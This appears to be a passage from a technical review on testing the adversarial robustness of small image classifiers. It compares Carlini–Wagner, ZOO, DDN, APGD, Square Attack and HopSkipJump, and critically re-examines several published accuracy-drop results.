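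| f levels off above zero after the image has moved | c is too small, or the attack is in a local minimum | Add binary search steps, then restarts |
| f jumps up and down without settling | The learning rate is too high, or the model is random or discontinuous | Lower the rate, then pass the same image through twice and compare the outputs |
| f reaches zero but the program records no success | The success check is wrong | Classify the altered image separately |

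The following order is a judgement that puts the cheap checks first:

1. Run the attack on an undefended network of the same shape. It should succeed on every image.
2. Multiply that network's logits by 100 and attack it again. The labels have not changed, so the success rate and distances should hardly change either. An attack that fails here would also fail on a distilled model.
3. Attack the defended model with no distance limit, and plot the loss for any failures.
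4. Double the iterations on 100 images.
5. Add random noise to each surviving image, at the largest distance of interest, and classify 1,000 noisy copies. Any misclassified copy is an adversarial example that the attack missed.
6. Restart from several random points. This matters most when the gradient is zero at the original image, because it may not be zero a short distance away.
7. Run the transfer test, then recalculate the curve from the smallest distance found for each image by any method.

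### Quantised models

A quantised model saves memory and time by rounding its weights, and often the values passed between its layers, to a few discrete levels. Rounding only the weights leaves the gradient usable. But if the model also rounds the values between layers, backpropagation returns zero unless the software substitutes another derivative, because the rounding function is flat between jumps and its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere.

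The usual substitute is to round on the forward pass and ignore the rounding on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues developed a general version of this for shattered gradients. The resulting gradient is approximate, so the attack may need more iterations than on an ordinary network. Galloway and colleagues' binarised networks are an extreme case.

ZOO can cross the jumps if h is large enough, but the resulting gradient estimate may be coarse. Suppose the difference between two logits comes in steps of 0.1 and changes at a rate of 2 as a pixel gets brighter. For the two shifted copies to differ by ten steps, h has to be 0.25, a quarter of the pixel's range. The estimate is then an average over half that range.

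The simplest approach is often to attack the full-precision network that the quantised model was made from. The two usually have almost the same decision boundaries, so a small κ may be enough for the adversarial examples to transfer. The tester should take both the label and the success count from the quantised model.

### Randomised models

Some defences add random noise to the image or to the network's internal values on every pass. The noise makes each gradient unreliable, so the attack may miss adversarial examples. The noise can also make the attack look too successful, because Carlini's program stores an image as soon as the model misclassifies it once. If the model gets a certain image wrong on 1% of passes, and the attack stays near that image for 1,000 iterations, the attack is almost certain to record a success.

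A stored image therefore needs a fresh test, for example 100 passes. The report should state what share of those passes must give a wrong label for the image to count as adversarial. More than half is a natural threshold if the defence takes a majority vote.

For ZOO, noise is a severe problem at the original h of 0.0001. If randomness shifts the loss by about 0.01 on each query, the error in the estimated slope is about

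0.01 × √2 / 0.0002 = 71

An error of about 71 in the estimated slope would hide a true slope of 2. Averaging n repeats divides the error only by √n, so it would take about 1,250 repeats just to bring the error down to the size of the slope. With a step size of h = 0.05, the error is 0.14 without any averaging.

Carlini–Wagner needs averaging too, but each of its gradients covers the whole image. Averaging the gradient over 20 or 30 random draws per iteration is a reasonable start, and the tester can double that number to see whether the distances fall. A tester who controls the model could instead fix the random numbers during the attack. Both attacks then work normally, but only against a single draw of the noise, so the adversarial examples may fail on the next one. They count only if they also fool the model with the randomness turned back on.

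## Reading published accuracy drops on small models

Many papers report an attack's result as an accuracy drop, the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under attack, in percentage points. Without a distance limit, the drop should be about as large as the clean accuracy, so a smaller drop means the attack failed on some images. The five evaluations below date from 2019 to 2025, and two include ZOO as well as Carlini–Wagner.

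### Does a simpler network resist better?

Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, attacked five networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The simplest network has only three fully connected layers. LeNet, an early design for reading digits, adds two convolutional layers, and the "simple CNN" is also shallow. MobileNetV2 and VGG11 are standard designs with many more layers. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent before any attack, after Carlini–Wagner and after DeepFool, calculated from the paper's clean accuracies and drops.

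| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92 / 81 / 1 | 87 / 55 / 11 | 39 / 27 / 12 |
| LeNet | 91 / 85 / −2 | 82 / 54 / 10 | 48 / 30 / 21 |
| Simple CNN | 96 / 10 / 24 | 89 / 11 / 6 | 61 / 16 / 17 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96 / 79 / 0 | 84 / 9 / 30 | 18 / 13 / 7 |
| VGG11 | 96 / 94 / 3 | 87 / 74 / 9 | 50 / 35 / 19 |

Zarras et al. conclude that simpler architectures sometimes did better than complex ones, but their results, even at face value, show no consistent trend with complexity. Under Carlini–Wagner, for example, the fully connected network kept 55% on Fashion-MNIST and MobileNetV2 only 9%. But the simple CNN lost the most accuracy on all three datasets, and VGG11, the largest network, lost the least on two of them.

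Most of the differences between networks disappear when the DeepFool results are included. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy after Carlini–Wagner ranges from 9% to 74%, but the lower of each network's Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool accuracies ranges only from 6% to 11%. On MNIST, VGG11 kept 94% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner and 3% under DeepFool. The 94% measures how often Carlini–Wagner failed, because the attack has no distance limit and could have succeeded on every image that DeepFool altered successfully.

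The paper gives the attack's confidence margin and number of iterations, but not the number of search steps, the initial c or any distances. Without distances, readers can't rank the five networks by robustness. Without the missing search settings, it is hard to say why the attack failed. The code works on the simple CNN, so the settings were most likely adequate for that network but too weak for the others. Zarras et al. acknowledge that their fixed settings may have limited the attacks. They also ran each attack five times and averaged the results, which reduces random variation but can't correct a search that always stops too early.

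Two of the paper's explanations also fail. DeepFool fooled VGG11 on nearly every digit, so the network's depth did not protect it. Carlini–Wagner computes a gradient at every iteration, so the fully connected network did not do well because the attack relies little on gradients. Another result also suggests weak attack settings. On MNIST, the one-step fast gradient sign method lowered the fully connected network's accuracy by 68 points, while projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many such steps, lowered it by 33. None of these networks has a defence that could explain why the one-step attack was more effective.

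Low clean accuracy also explains MobileNetV2's apparent success on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy dropped the least, by 5 points, but it started at 18%, and guessing gives 10%. It lost 28% of its clean accuracy, compared with 30% for VGG11 and 31% for the fully connected network. The impossible −2% for LeNet under DeepFool comes from using a clean accuracy of 91%. The paper lists a clean misclassification rate of 6% for that network, which implies an accuracy of 94% and would make the DeepFool result 1%.

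According to PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer called the finding about simpler models a valuable observation for designing resilient models where resources are limited. Another asked for the attack settings, some of which appear in the published version. Neither asked for distances. The study establishes the narrower but still useful findings that none of the five networks withstood all four attacks and that the same attack settings can defeat one network and barely affect another.

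An earlier test had an even larger gap between attacks. Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 128 units. It kept 97.7% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner, 1.4% under PGD and 1.0% under DeepFool. They give no settings for Carlini–Wagner, but they do report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, which converts to an L2 distance. For a 28 × 28 image,

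L2 distance = 28 × 10^(−PSNR/20)

| Attack | Accuracy left | PSNR | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.7% | 13.4 | 6.0 |
| PGD | 1.4% | 13.5 | 5.9 |
| Basic iterative method | 2% | 22.6 | 2.1 |
| DeepFool | 1.0% | 2.6 | 20.7 |

A distance of 6.0 is more than four times what Carlini–Wagner usually needs on MNIST, yet the network reportedly still classified 97.7% of the digits correctly. That is about what such a network scores on unmodified digits, and the PSNR is almost the same as for PGD. The accuracy and the PSNR may have come from different sets of images. Either way, the 97.7% accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

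DeepFool's 1.0% is also uninformative, because a distance of 20.7 is more than enough to turn any digit completely grey. The best evidence comes from the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. BIM left 2% accuracy at a distance of about 2.1, so the network is fragile. Zarras et al. ran DeepFool from the same library and found that its changes were easier to see than those of the other attacks, so their DeepFool results may also come from large distances.

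### From a 100-point drop to 0.31

Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, tested a form of adversarial training that also penalises large weights. It minimises

loss on clean images + loss on adversarial examples + 0.005 · ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The abstract reports that this cut the accuracy drop under Carlini–Wagner on MNIST from 100% to 0.31%. The figure fits two of their six networks, ResNet101 and DenseNet121. Both are large designs, although the images are small.

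A second method, ensemble training, uses adversarial examples from all four attacks in the study. The table gives ResNet101's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Fast gradient sign | PGD | BIM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 100.00 | 45.31 | 7.81 | 23.44 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, weight penalty | 99.06 | 25.00 | 99.06 | 0.00 | 98.75 |
| MNIST, ensemble | 98.75 | 98.12 | 98.75 | 98.75 | 98.12 |
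| CIFAR-10, no defence | 95.63 | 64.38 | 46.88 | 45.00 | 82.43 |
| CIFAR-10, weight penalty | 85.31 | 16.88 | 85.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 83.44 | 41.25 | 83.44 | 15.94 | 65.94 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack had no explicit distance limit, one search step with c = 1.0, and 100 iterations at a learning rate of 0.001. This gave each image a fiftieth of the updates in the quick check recommended earlier. With only one search step, the attack could not retry with a larger c if 1.0 was too small. At that learning rate, 100 updates also move each stored value by only about 0.1. If the attack used tanh, a mid-grey pixel could go from 0.5 to about 0.55, and a black one would hardly change. The settings therefore limited the distance in practice.

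The BIM results contradict the claim of robustness. The weight-penalised network that kept 98.75% accuracy under Carlini–Wagner fell to 0% under BIM, which could change each pixel by up to 0.1. (Its clean accuracy is the same in the results for all four attacks, so it was presumably one network throughout.) BIM found an adversarial example for every image, and each would have counted as a success for an attack without a distance limit. The 0.31-point drop under Carlini–Wagner therefore shows only that a very short run failed. The defended network did worse than the undefended one under both BIM and the fast gradient sign method.

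The CIFAR-10 results cast more doubt on the attack, which left the undefended network with 82.43% accuracy. Changes far smaller than these settings allowed usually fool undefended CIFAR-10 networks, so something in the set-up other than the allowed distance must have stopped the attack. The same settings left the weight-penalised network with 0% accuracy, so the defence appears to have made the network far weaker.

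The PGD results have a similar problem. PGD did not lower the weight-penalised network's accuracy on either dataset, while BIM, which is nearly the same attack, reduced it to zero. The abstract's other headline result, that the accuracy drop under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.93% to 0.00%, is therefore just as doubtful.

The paper's results also contradict each other. For a weight-penalised ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the main results show 0% accuracy, but the comparison with older defences shows 91.50%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the two figures are 0% and 70%. Until Pham and colleagues explain the difference, the paper does not support their claim that the method beats those defences on these datasets.

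The sample was also small, though this is a minor problem compared with the weak attack. Every MNIST accuracy in the paper corresponds to a whole number of images out of 64 for undefended networks and out of 320 for defended ones. If those were the sample sizes, 0.31% is one image out of 320.

A third method penalised large gradients, and most of its zero drops in accuracy have a different cause. Five of the six MNIST networks trained this way had a clean accuracy of 13.44% and the same accuracy under every attack. A network that gives every digit the same label would produce this pattern. These networks show no drop because their accuracy was already very low. Pham and colleagues suggest using such networks to detect attacks, but they report no detection rates.

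Ensemble training has better support. On MNIST, it kept ResNet101's accuracy at 98% or higher under the fast gradient sign method and BIM, both of which had greatly reduced the undefended network's accuracy. This is reasonable evidence of resistance to those attacks when each pixel can change by up to 0.1. It doesn't extend to L2 distances, or to CIFAR-10, where accuracy under BIM was 16%. Pham and colleagues also deserve credit for publishing their settings and the results of all four attacks on every network, which lets readers see these problems.

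### Both attacks on quantised networks

Two papers compare Carlini–Wagner and ZOO directly on quantised networks. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks with six convolutional layers. Some had only their weights rounded, and others also had the values passed between layers rounded. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, attacked ResNet-8, a small CIFAR-10 network for microcontrollers. The table gives the accuracy after each attack, then the mean L2 distance.

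| Network | Clean accuracy | Carlini–Wagner | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernhard and colleagues, full precision | 89% | 3%, 0.58 | 0%, 0.72 |
| Weights only, 2 bits | 88% | 6%, 0.60 | 0%, 0.74 |
| Weights and layer values, 1 bit | 79% | 11%, 0.78 | 56%, 0.10 |
| Weights and layer values, 2 bits | 87% | 6%, 0.60 | 83%, 0.13 |
| Weights and layer values, 4 bits | 88% | 5%, 0.60 | 73%, 1.09 |
| Costa and Pinto, full precision | 88.3% | 0.0%, 0.08 | 24.7%, 0.31 |
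| 8 bits, attacked directly | 87.5% | Not run | 87.5%, 0.00 |
| 8 bits, examples made at full precision | 87.5% | 75.7%, 0.08 | 39.6%, 0.31 |

Bernhard and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 test images with the same settings: ten search steps of 100 iterations, an initial c of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. Both attacks worked on the full-precision network and on the networks with only their weights rounded. On the 2-bit network with rounded layer values, accuracy fell by 81 points under Carlini–Wagner but by only 4 under ZOO, so testing with ZOO alone would have made the network look robust.

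Carlini–Wagner succeeded because the software ignored the rounding when it computed gradients. ZOO had to estimate gradients with the rounding in place, which can make the estimates zero or enormous. Bernhard and colleagues call this gradient masking and conclude that quantisation gives no reliable protection.

A larger difference step h might have helped ZOO. The paper used the code published with ZOO, presumably with its usual h of 0.0001, and does not report trying other values. SPSA, another black-box attack, shifts all the pixels at once. With shifts of 0.01, it reduced the accuracy of the 2-bit and 4-bit networks to 0%, so black-box access was not what limited ZOO.

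The distances in this study are less reliable than the accuracies. On the 2-bit network, ZOO's mean distance was 0.13 and Carlini–Wagner's was 0.60. Bernhard and colleagues attribute ZOO's shorter distance to better gradient estimates, but its mean covers only its few successes, probably on images that were already close to a decision boundary. On the 4-bit network, ZOO's mean distance was longer than Carlini–Wagner's. They found that increasing the iterations from 100 to 1,000 barely changed the accuracy but shortened the distances. Their 100-iteration runs are therefore good evidence that adversarial examples exist, but not of how close the nearest ones are to the original images.

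In the microcontroller study, ZOO's average distance on the 8-bit network was 0.00. The attack left the images unchanged on average, so the unchanged accuracy of 87.5% does not show how well the network resists attack. Costa and Pinto estimated slopes on the same networks and found that 88% were exactly zero at 8 bits and 70% at full precision, which may help explain why ZOO did poorly on both. They had aimed to configure every attack to bring the full-precision network's accuracy below chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, but ZOO only reduced it to 24.7%.

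They also made adversarial examples on the full-precision network and tried them on the 8-bit one. ZOO's examples cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 39.6%, which shows that attacking it directly had missed many adversarial examples. Carlini–Wagner's examples left accuracy at 75.7%, but this does not make ZOO the stronger attack, because its perturbations were almost four times as large. Carlini–Wagner's perturbations averaged 0.08, small enough for the rounding of pixel values alone to push many examples back across the decision boundary.

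Bernhard and colleagues tried confidence margins from 5 to 25 to help adversarial examples transfer. The best Carlini–Wagner examples from the full-precision network left 32–41% accuracy on the networks with 2 to 4 bits throughout, while ZOO's examples left 76–84%. On the microcontroller network, ZOO's examples lowered accuracy more than Carlini–Wagner's, so the two attacks can't be ranked in general from either transfer result.

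Costa and Pinto also conclude that lower precision moves images further from the decision boundary. Part of their evidence is that the mean distance of adversarial examples from an attack using only the predicted label rose from 0.19 at full precision to 1.38 at 8 bits. But Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, run at full precision, produced examples with a mean L2 distance of 0.26 that reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 5.6%. Most images therefore have adversarial examples much closer than 1.38. Quantisation may still increase the distance somewhat, but much of the sevenfold rise must come from the label-only attack being less effective on the 8-bit network.

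Each study reports distances and checks ZOO's failures in another way, which reveals something that a single accuracy drop would have hidden. Costa and Pinto recognised the masking themselves and left ZOO out of their later tests of defences.

### The questions that separated these figures

A complete list of settings was not what made a result informative. Pham and colleagues gave every main setting for Carlini–Wagner, and this made the weakness of the attack easier to see but did not rescue the conclusion. Four other questions did more to sort the results:

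1. **Does the attack defeat an undefended network with the same settings?** Both attacks passed this test in the study by Bernhard and colleagues. Carlini–Wagner failed it on most of the networks tested by Zarras et al., and ZOO failed it on the full-precision microcontroller network.
2. **Did another attack leave less accuracy on the same network?** If its perturbations are within the same limit, the lower figure is the one to use. For the weight-penalised MNIST network, that is 0%, not 98.75%.
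3. **How far did the images move?** A distance of 0.00 means that the attack never got started, and one of 20.7 means that it destroyed the digit.
4. **Could the network classify clean images?** A drop of zero from 13.44% says nothing about resistance to attack.

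## When a different attack gives a better answer

Testers can find out whether another attack would lower accuracy further only by running it. For testers with access to the weights, newer attacks match Carlini–Wagner's distances with a small fraction of the computation, and they often find closer adversarial examples on defended networks. ZOO is even less efficient relative to newer black-box attacks, some of which fool a CIFAR-10 classifier with fewer queries, on average, than ZOO uses in one iteration.

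### How DDN avoids the search for c

Carlini–Wagner needs a binary search because the right c differs from image to image. In Rony and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the best values the search found ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values than ordinary ones.

Their own attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), has no c. It keeps the direction of the perturbation separate from its size, ε, and repeats three steps:

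1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image, rescale it to a set length, and add it to the perturbation.
2. Reduce ε by 5% if the current image fools the network, or increase it by 5% if it doesn't.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, add it to the original image, and clip the pixels to between 0 and 1.

The size starts at 1, and the length of the gradient step shrinks from 1 to 0.01 over the run. DDN then returns the closest adversarial example it found. The gradient affects only the perturbation's direction, so it doesn't matter that the slope of cross-entropy is tiny at the original image and steep at the boundary.

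In the two-pixel example used earlier to trace the binary search, the true minimum distance is 0.2. The gradient always points the same way there, so DDN changes only the perturbation's size, ε. It rises to 1.05 in the first iteration and then falls by 5% at a time, reaching 0.203 at iteration 33. The next reduction takes the image back across the boundary, so ε grows again. An increase and a reduction together multiply ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each crossing lands slightly closer to the minimum, and by iteration 45 DDN has an adversarial example at 0.2004. Plain gradient descent with a suitable c took 80 iterations to get that close, not counting the search for c.

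Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on networks with the same designs as Carlini and Wagner's. The times are for 1,000 images on one graphics processor.

| Attack | MNIST, mean L2 | MNIST, gradients per image | MNIST, time | CIFAR-10, mean L2 | CIFAR-10, gradients per image | CIFAR-10, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 iterations | 1.40 | 54,007 | 857 s | 0.154 | 36,009 | 1,793 s |
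| Carlini–Wagner, 100 iterations, fixed c | 1.59 | 100 | 1.7 s | 0.173 | 91 | 4.6 s |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.46 | 100 | 1.5 s | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 s |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.42 | 1,000 | 14.9 s | 0.148 | 1,000 | 47.6 s |

The full Carlini–Wagner run was still 2% better than the longer DDN run on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 DDN was better after only 100 iterations. The short Carlini–Wagner run did worst on both datasets, even though Rony and colleagues tuned its learning rate and c for each dataset and left DDN's settings unchanged. It did especially badly on hard targets. When the target was the hardest wrong digit for each MNIST image, it succeeded 32% of the time, while DDN always succeeded with the same number of iterations.

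Even a full Carlini–Wagner run can miss many adversarial examples that other attacks find on a defended network. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, its mean distance was 2.08, compared with 1.84 for DDN. Robust accuracy at ε = 1.5 was 73.0% under Carlini–Wagner and 69.9% under DDN. Neither attack alone was enough, since taking the smallest distance for each image across both attacks and DeepFool lowered robust accuracy to 67.3%.

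### Where Carlini–Wagner ranks

Several other white-box attacks adjust the permitted perturbation size or the penalty during the run. FMN (fast minimum-norm) changes the permitted size at every iteration, as DDN does, but first estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the loss and its gradient. ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian method, keeps a penalty like Carlini–Wagner's and adjusts its weight during the run instead of between runs. PDGD (primal-dual gradient descent) also updates the weight and the image together.

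APGD (auto-projected gradient descent) is a fixed-budget attack that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best image so far. Cinà and colleagues adapted it to search for the smallest perturbation by running it at a series of ε values.

Their benchmark, which allows each attack about 1,000 updates, ranks DDN and APGD joint first for L2 on CIFAR-10. The published top five does not include Carlini–Wagner or ALMA. The figures below are averages of their scores on the five individual models, which is how the benchmark ranks attacks.

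| Attack | Average | Undefended | Certified defence | Calibrated adversarial training | k-Winners-Take-All | Adversarial training with data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9 | 98.0 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 96.6 |
| APGD | 92.9 | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| PDGD | 91.7 | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 |
| FMN | 90.8 | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 81.8 | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 |
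| ALMA | 76.0 | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, Torchattacks | 64.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 |

A targeted version of APGD came third, with 92.2. Of the five Carlini–Wagner implementations, AdvLib's was the best and Torchattacks' was the worst. Even the basic iterative method, run at several values of ε in Foolbox, averaged 88.3, well above both.

Most of Carlini–Wagner's deficit comes from the defended models. On the undefended network, AdvLib's version is only two points behind DDN. The largest gap is on the network with a certified defence, which is trained so that a verifier can prove some of its robustness. That network is the most relevant to testing small classifiers, since the attacks ran about 80 times faster on it than on the undefended one, which suggests it is much smaller. It misclassified 61% of the unmodified images. Of the rest, AdvLib's Carlini–Wagner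 failed on about 31%, and DDN failed on none. If this network has shallow gradients, the attack needs a large c, which a search limited to 1,000 updates may not reach.

Carlini–Wagner has to divide its updates among several values of c, so the limit on updates weakens it more than the other attacks. With 90,000 updates per image, a tester should expect a smaller gap than the one in the table, but the results for the adversarially trained MNIST network show that some gap may remain.

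AdvLib's default version of DDN rounds the pixels to 256 levels during the attack and averages 88.5, while the version labelled DDN-NQ, presumably without rounding, reaches 92.9. The default is safer for producing valid image files, because with DDN-NQ the tester has to round the results and check the labels again.

### Combining attacks under a query limit

Since no attack was best on every model, Scionis and colleagues asked which combination of attacks gives the lowest robustness–perturbation curve for a given number of queries. They tested 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Their pool of seven minimum-norm attacks did not include Carlini–Wagner. Six of the seven work in L2: DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, its variant PDPGD, and a version of APGD that adjusts ε within one run.

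They built the ensembles on 17 of the models. Each ensemble starts with no attacks, and the method repeatedly adds the block of queries that raises the average optimality score most per query. A block can be used for a new attack, a longer run, a random restart, or a run aimed at one of the nine most likely wrong classes. For each image, the ensemble keeps the smallest distance that any of its members found.

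In L2, the ensemble split its 4,000 queries per image among ALMA (1,000), PDGD (1,400) and the APGD variant (1,600). DDN and FMN received none, although both did well in AttackBench. An attack improves an ensemble only if it finds adversarial examples that the others miss, and DDN and FMN may have mostly found the same ones. ALMA's inclusion is less surprising than its average of 76.0 suggests, because two defences caused most of its losses.

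Scionis and colleagues then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the other 13 models. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks used in most published rankings of robust models, and it measures accuracy at one ε at a time. In L2, the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on 12 of the 13 models. The ensemble's mean score was 98.8, and AutoAttack's was about 97.1. Raising the limit to 12,000 queries increased the ensemble's mean to 99.6.

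These scores favour the ensembles somewhat, because the best known curve comes from the same pool of attacks and AutoAttack's curve is interpolated between ten values of ε. Robust accuracy at the standard ε is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models. The gains were small on CIFAR-10, at most 0.8 points with 4,000 queries, but reached 3.5 points on ImageNet. AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries per image on these models. Under L∞, AutoAttack remained slightly ahead at the standard ε, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't hold for every distance.

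The choice of ε mattered more than the choice between these two strong methods. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at different values of ε in L2, 17 moved by at least five places. They propose ranking each model by the area under its curve instead. They construct a hypothetical best model by taking, for each image, the largest distance that any model achieved, then divide each model's area by the area for this best model. The resulting order hardly changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, but it depended on the distance measure, with the model ranked first in L∞ coming 16th in L2.

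These experiments did not test small classifiers. All 30 models had been trained for robustness, none were MNIST networks, and the pool contained only gradient-based attacks, which Scionis and colleagues say cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. The method of mixing attacks and keeping the smallest distance should carry over to small classifiers, but the exact split of queries may not.

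### Black-box attacks that need fewer queries

ZOO needs many queries because it measures one pixel at a time. NES (natural evolution strategies), like AutoZOOM, shifts all the pixels at once in random directions, then averages the results into a gradient estimate. It passes the estimate to projected gradient descent, as *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, say NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than measuring differences pixel by pixel.

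In an image with 3,072 values, a random direction and a single pixel each capture on average 1/3,072 of the gradient's squared length, so the random direction is no more informative. Its likelier advantage is that it lets the attack change the whole image sooner. On MNIST, the reduction of at least 93% that Tu and colleagues report for AutoZOOM would lower ZOO's highest mean query count for a first success from 35,738 to about 2,500.

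Square Attack uses random search and doesn't rely on gradients at all. It picks a random square in the image, changes the pixels inside it, and keeps the change if the model's score for the correct class falls relative to the scores for other classes. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), this avoids the problems of masked gradients but may be inefficient for targeted attacks.

Label-only attacks need even less information. HopSkipJump starts from a noisy image that the model misclassifies and uses binary search to move it towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary. There it tries a hundred or more small random shifts and records which ones change the label. It uses these results to average the shifts into a direction away from the boundary, takes a step that way, and then searches back towards the original image to find a closer boundary point.

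No published test has run all these attacks on the same small network, so the table includes results for different models and attack goals. The first row gives a limit rather than a measured mean.

| Attack | Model | Goal | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Small MNIST network | Smallest L2 distance | Up to 6.9 million |
| ZOO | Small MNIST network | First success, targeted | 13,325 to 35,738 |
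| HopSkipJump | Small MNIST network | Median L2 of 1.67 | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump | Small MNIST network | Median L2 of 1.48 | 20,000 |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 ResNet | Median L2 of 0.21 | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 ResNet | Median L2 of 0.13 | 20,000 |
| Bandit attack | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Success within L2 of 1.0 | 546 |
| Square Attack | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Success within L2 of 1.0 | 466 |
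| Square Attack | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Success within L∞ of 8/255 | 147 |

The L2 figures for Square Attack and the Bandit attack, which reuses earlier gradient estimates, come from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), by Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues. They stopped every attack at 1,000 queries. Within that limit, Square Attack succeeded on 87.8% of the images and Bandit on 82.7%. The means exclude failed attacks. The L∞ figure comes from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), which also tests its own attack, RIBA. RIBA needed only 107 queries on average, and both attacks in that paper's comparison fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly.

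These counts are low partly because the permitted changes are large. An L2 limit of 1.0 is about six times the distance Carlini–Wagner needs on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.7. Square Attack therefore quickly finds an adversarial example within ε, but gives little information about how close the nearest one is.

HopSkipJump is the better comparison for ZOO, because it also tries to minimise the distance. Its median distance of 1.48 on MNIST is close to ZOO's mean of 1.50, though the networks differ and a median isn't directly comparable to a mean. Even if early stopping cut ZOO's 6.9 million queries by nine tenths, HopSkipJump would have used less than a thirtieth of the remainder, and it needs only predicted labels, not probabilities. Probabilities help much more when any adversarial example within ε will do. *Random Logit Scaling*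 (2026) reports that the best score-based attacks then need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

A defence can also hinder score-based attacks without removing any adversarial examples. Javeri and colleagues altered the probabilities a model returns but not its labels, and Square Attack's L2 success rate fell from 87.8% to 4.2%. They did not test ZOO or a label-only attack, but ZOO relies on the same probabilities, and a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump would get the same labels as before. A service that resists score-based attacks therefore also needs a label-only test.

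### What still speaks for Carlini–Wagner and ZOO

Carlini–Wagner is still the right choice for comparing a new result with an older Carlini–Wagner result. A DDN distance of 0.15 could be smaller than a published Carlini–Wagner distance of 0.17 because the new model is weaker or because DDN is the better attack. Running Carlini–Wagner with the older paper's settings removes that doubt, and DDN's result can be reported alongside it.

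Carlini–Wagner also lets the tester set a confidence margin κ, the amount by which the wrong class's logit must exceed the correct class's. This is useful for transfer tests, which need examples with a chosen margin. DDN starts shrinking the perturbation as soon as the label changes, so its examples end up just past the decision boundary and often fail on a second model.

ZOO's best remaining use is the slope comparison recommended earlier, because it shows which pixels have a missing or wrong gradient. Comparing slopes along a random direction can reveal an error, but not which pixels it affects. On a large photograph, it makes sense to check only a sample of pixels.

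ZOO can also attack models that have no gradients, such as decision trees, if h is large enough to cross their thresholds. Square Attack and HopSkipJump can attack these models too, and they don't need an h chosen for each model's thresholds. ZOO is most reasonable for tables with a few numerical columns, where visiting every input takes few queries and Square Attack's squares have no meaning.

### Choosing an attack

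A tester who already has Carlini–Wagner results can check them by running DDN, which takes less than a minute for 1,000 iterations on 1,000 images with networks of this size. If keeping the smaller of the two attacks' distances for each image lowers robust accuracy by more than a percentage point at any ε of interest, the Carlini–Wagner run was too weak, and a third attack is worth adding. Even if robust accuracy doesn't change, APGD is a useful check on a defended model because it performed best of the attacks above against k-Winners-Take-All.

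The table assumes a small classifier and L2 distances unless it says otherwise. Several rows rely on results from larger models.

| Access | Purpose | Budget per image | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Quick estimate of the distances | 100 to 1,000 updates | DDN |
| Weights | Full curve for a report | 4,000 to 12,000 queries | DDN, APGD and PDGD, keeping the smallest distance. Add a long Carlini–Wagner run if time allows |
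| Weights | Accuracy at one standard ε | Up to about 7,500 queries | AutoAttack |
| Weights | Comparison with older papers | Up to 90,000 updates | Carlini–Wagner with the older paper's settings |
| Weights | Examples to try on another model | Up to 90,000 updates for each κ | Carlini–Wagner with several values of κ |
| Weights | Suspected gradient masking | 1,000 to 20,000 queries | Square Attack and HopSkipJump, alongside the white-box attack |
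| Weights | Finding which pixels have a faulty gradient | 2 queries per pixel value | ZOO's slope estimates |
| Probabilities | Any adversarial example within ε | Up to 1,000 queries | Square Attack |
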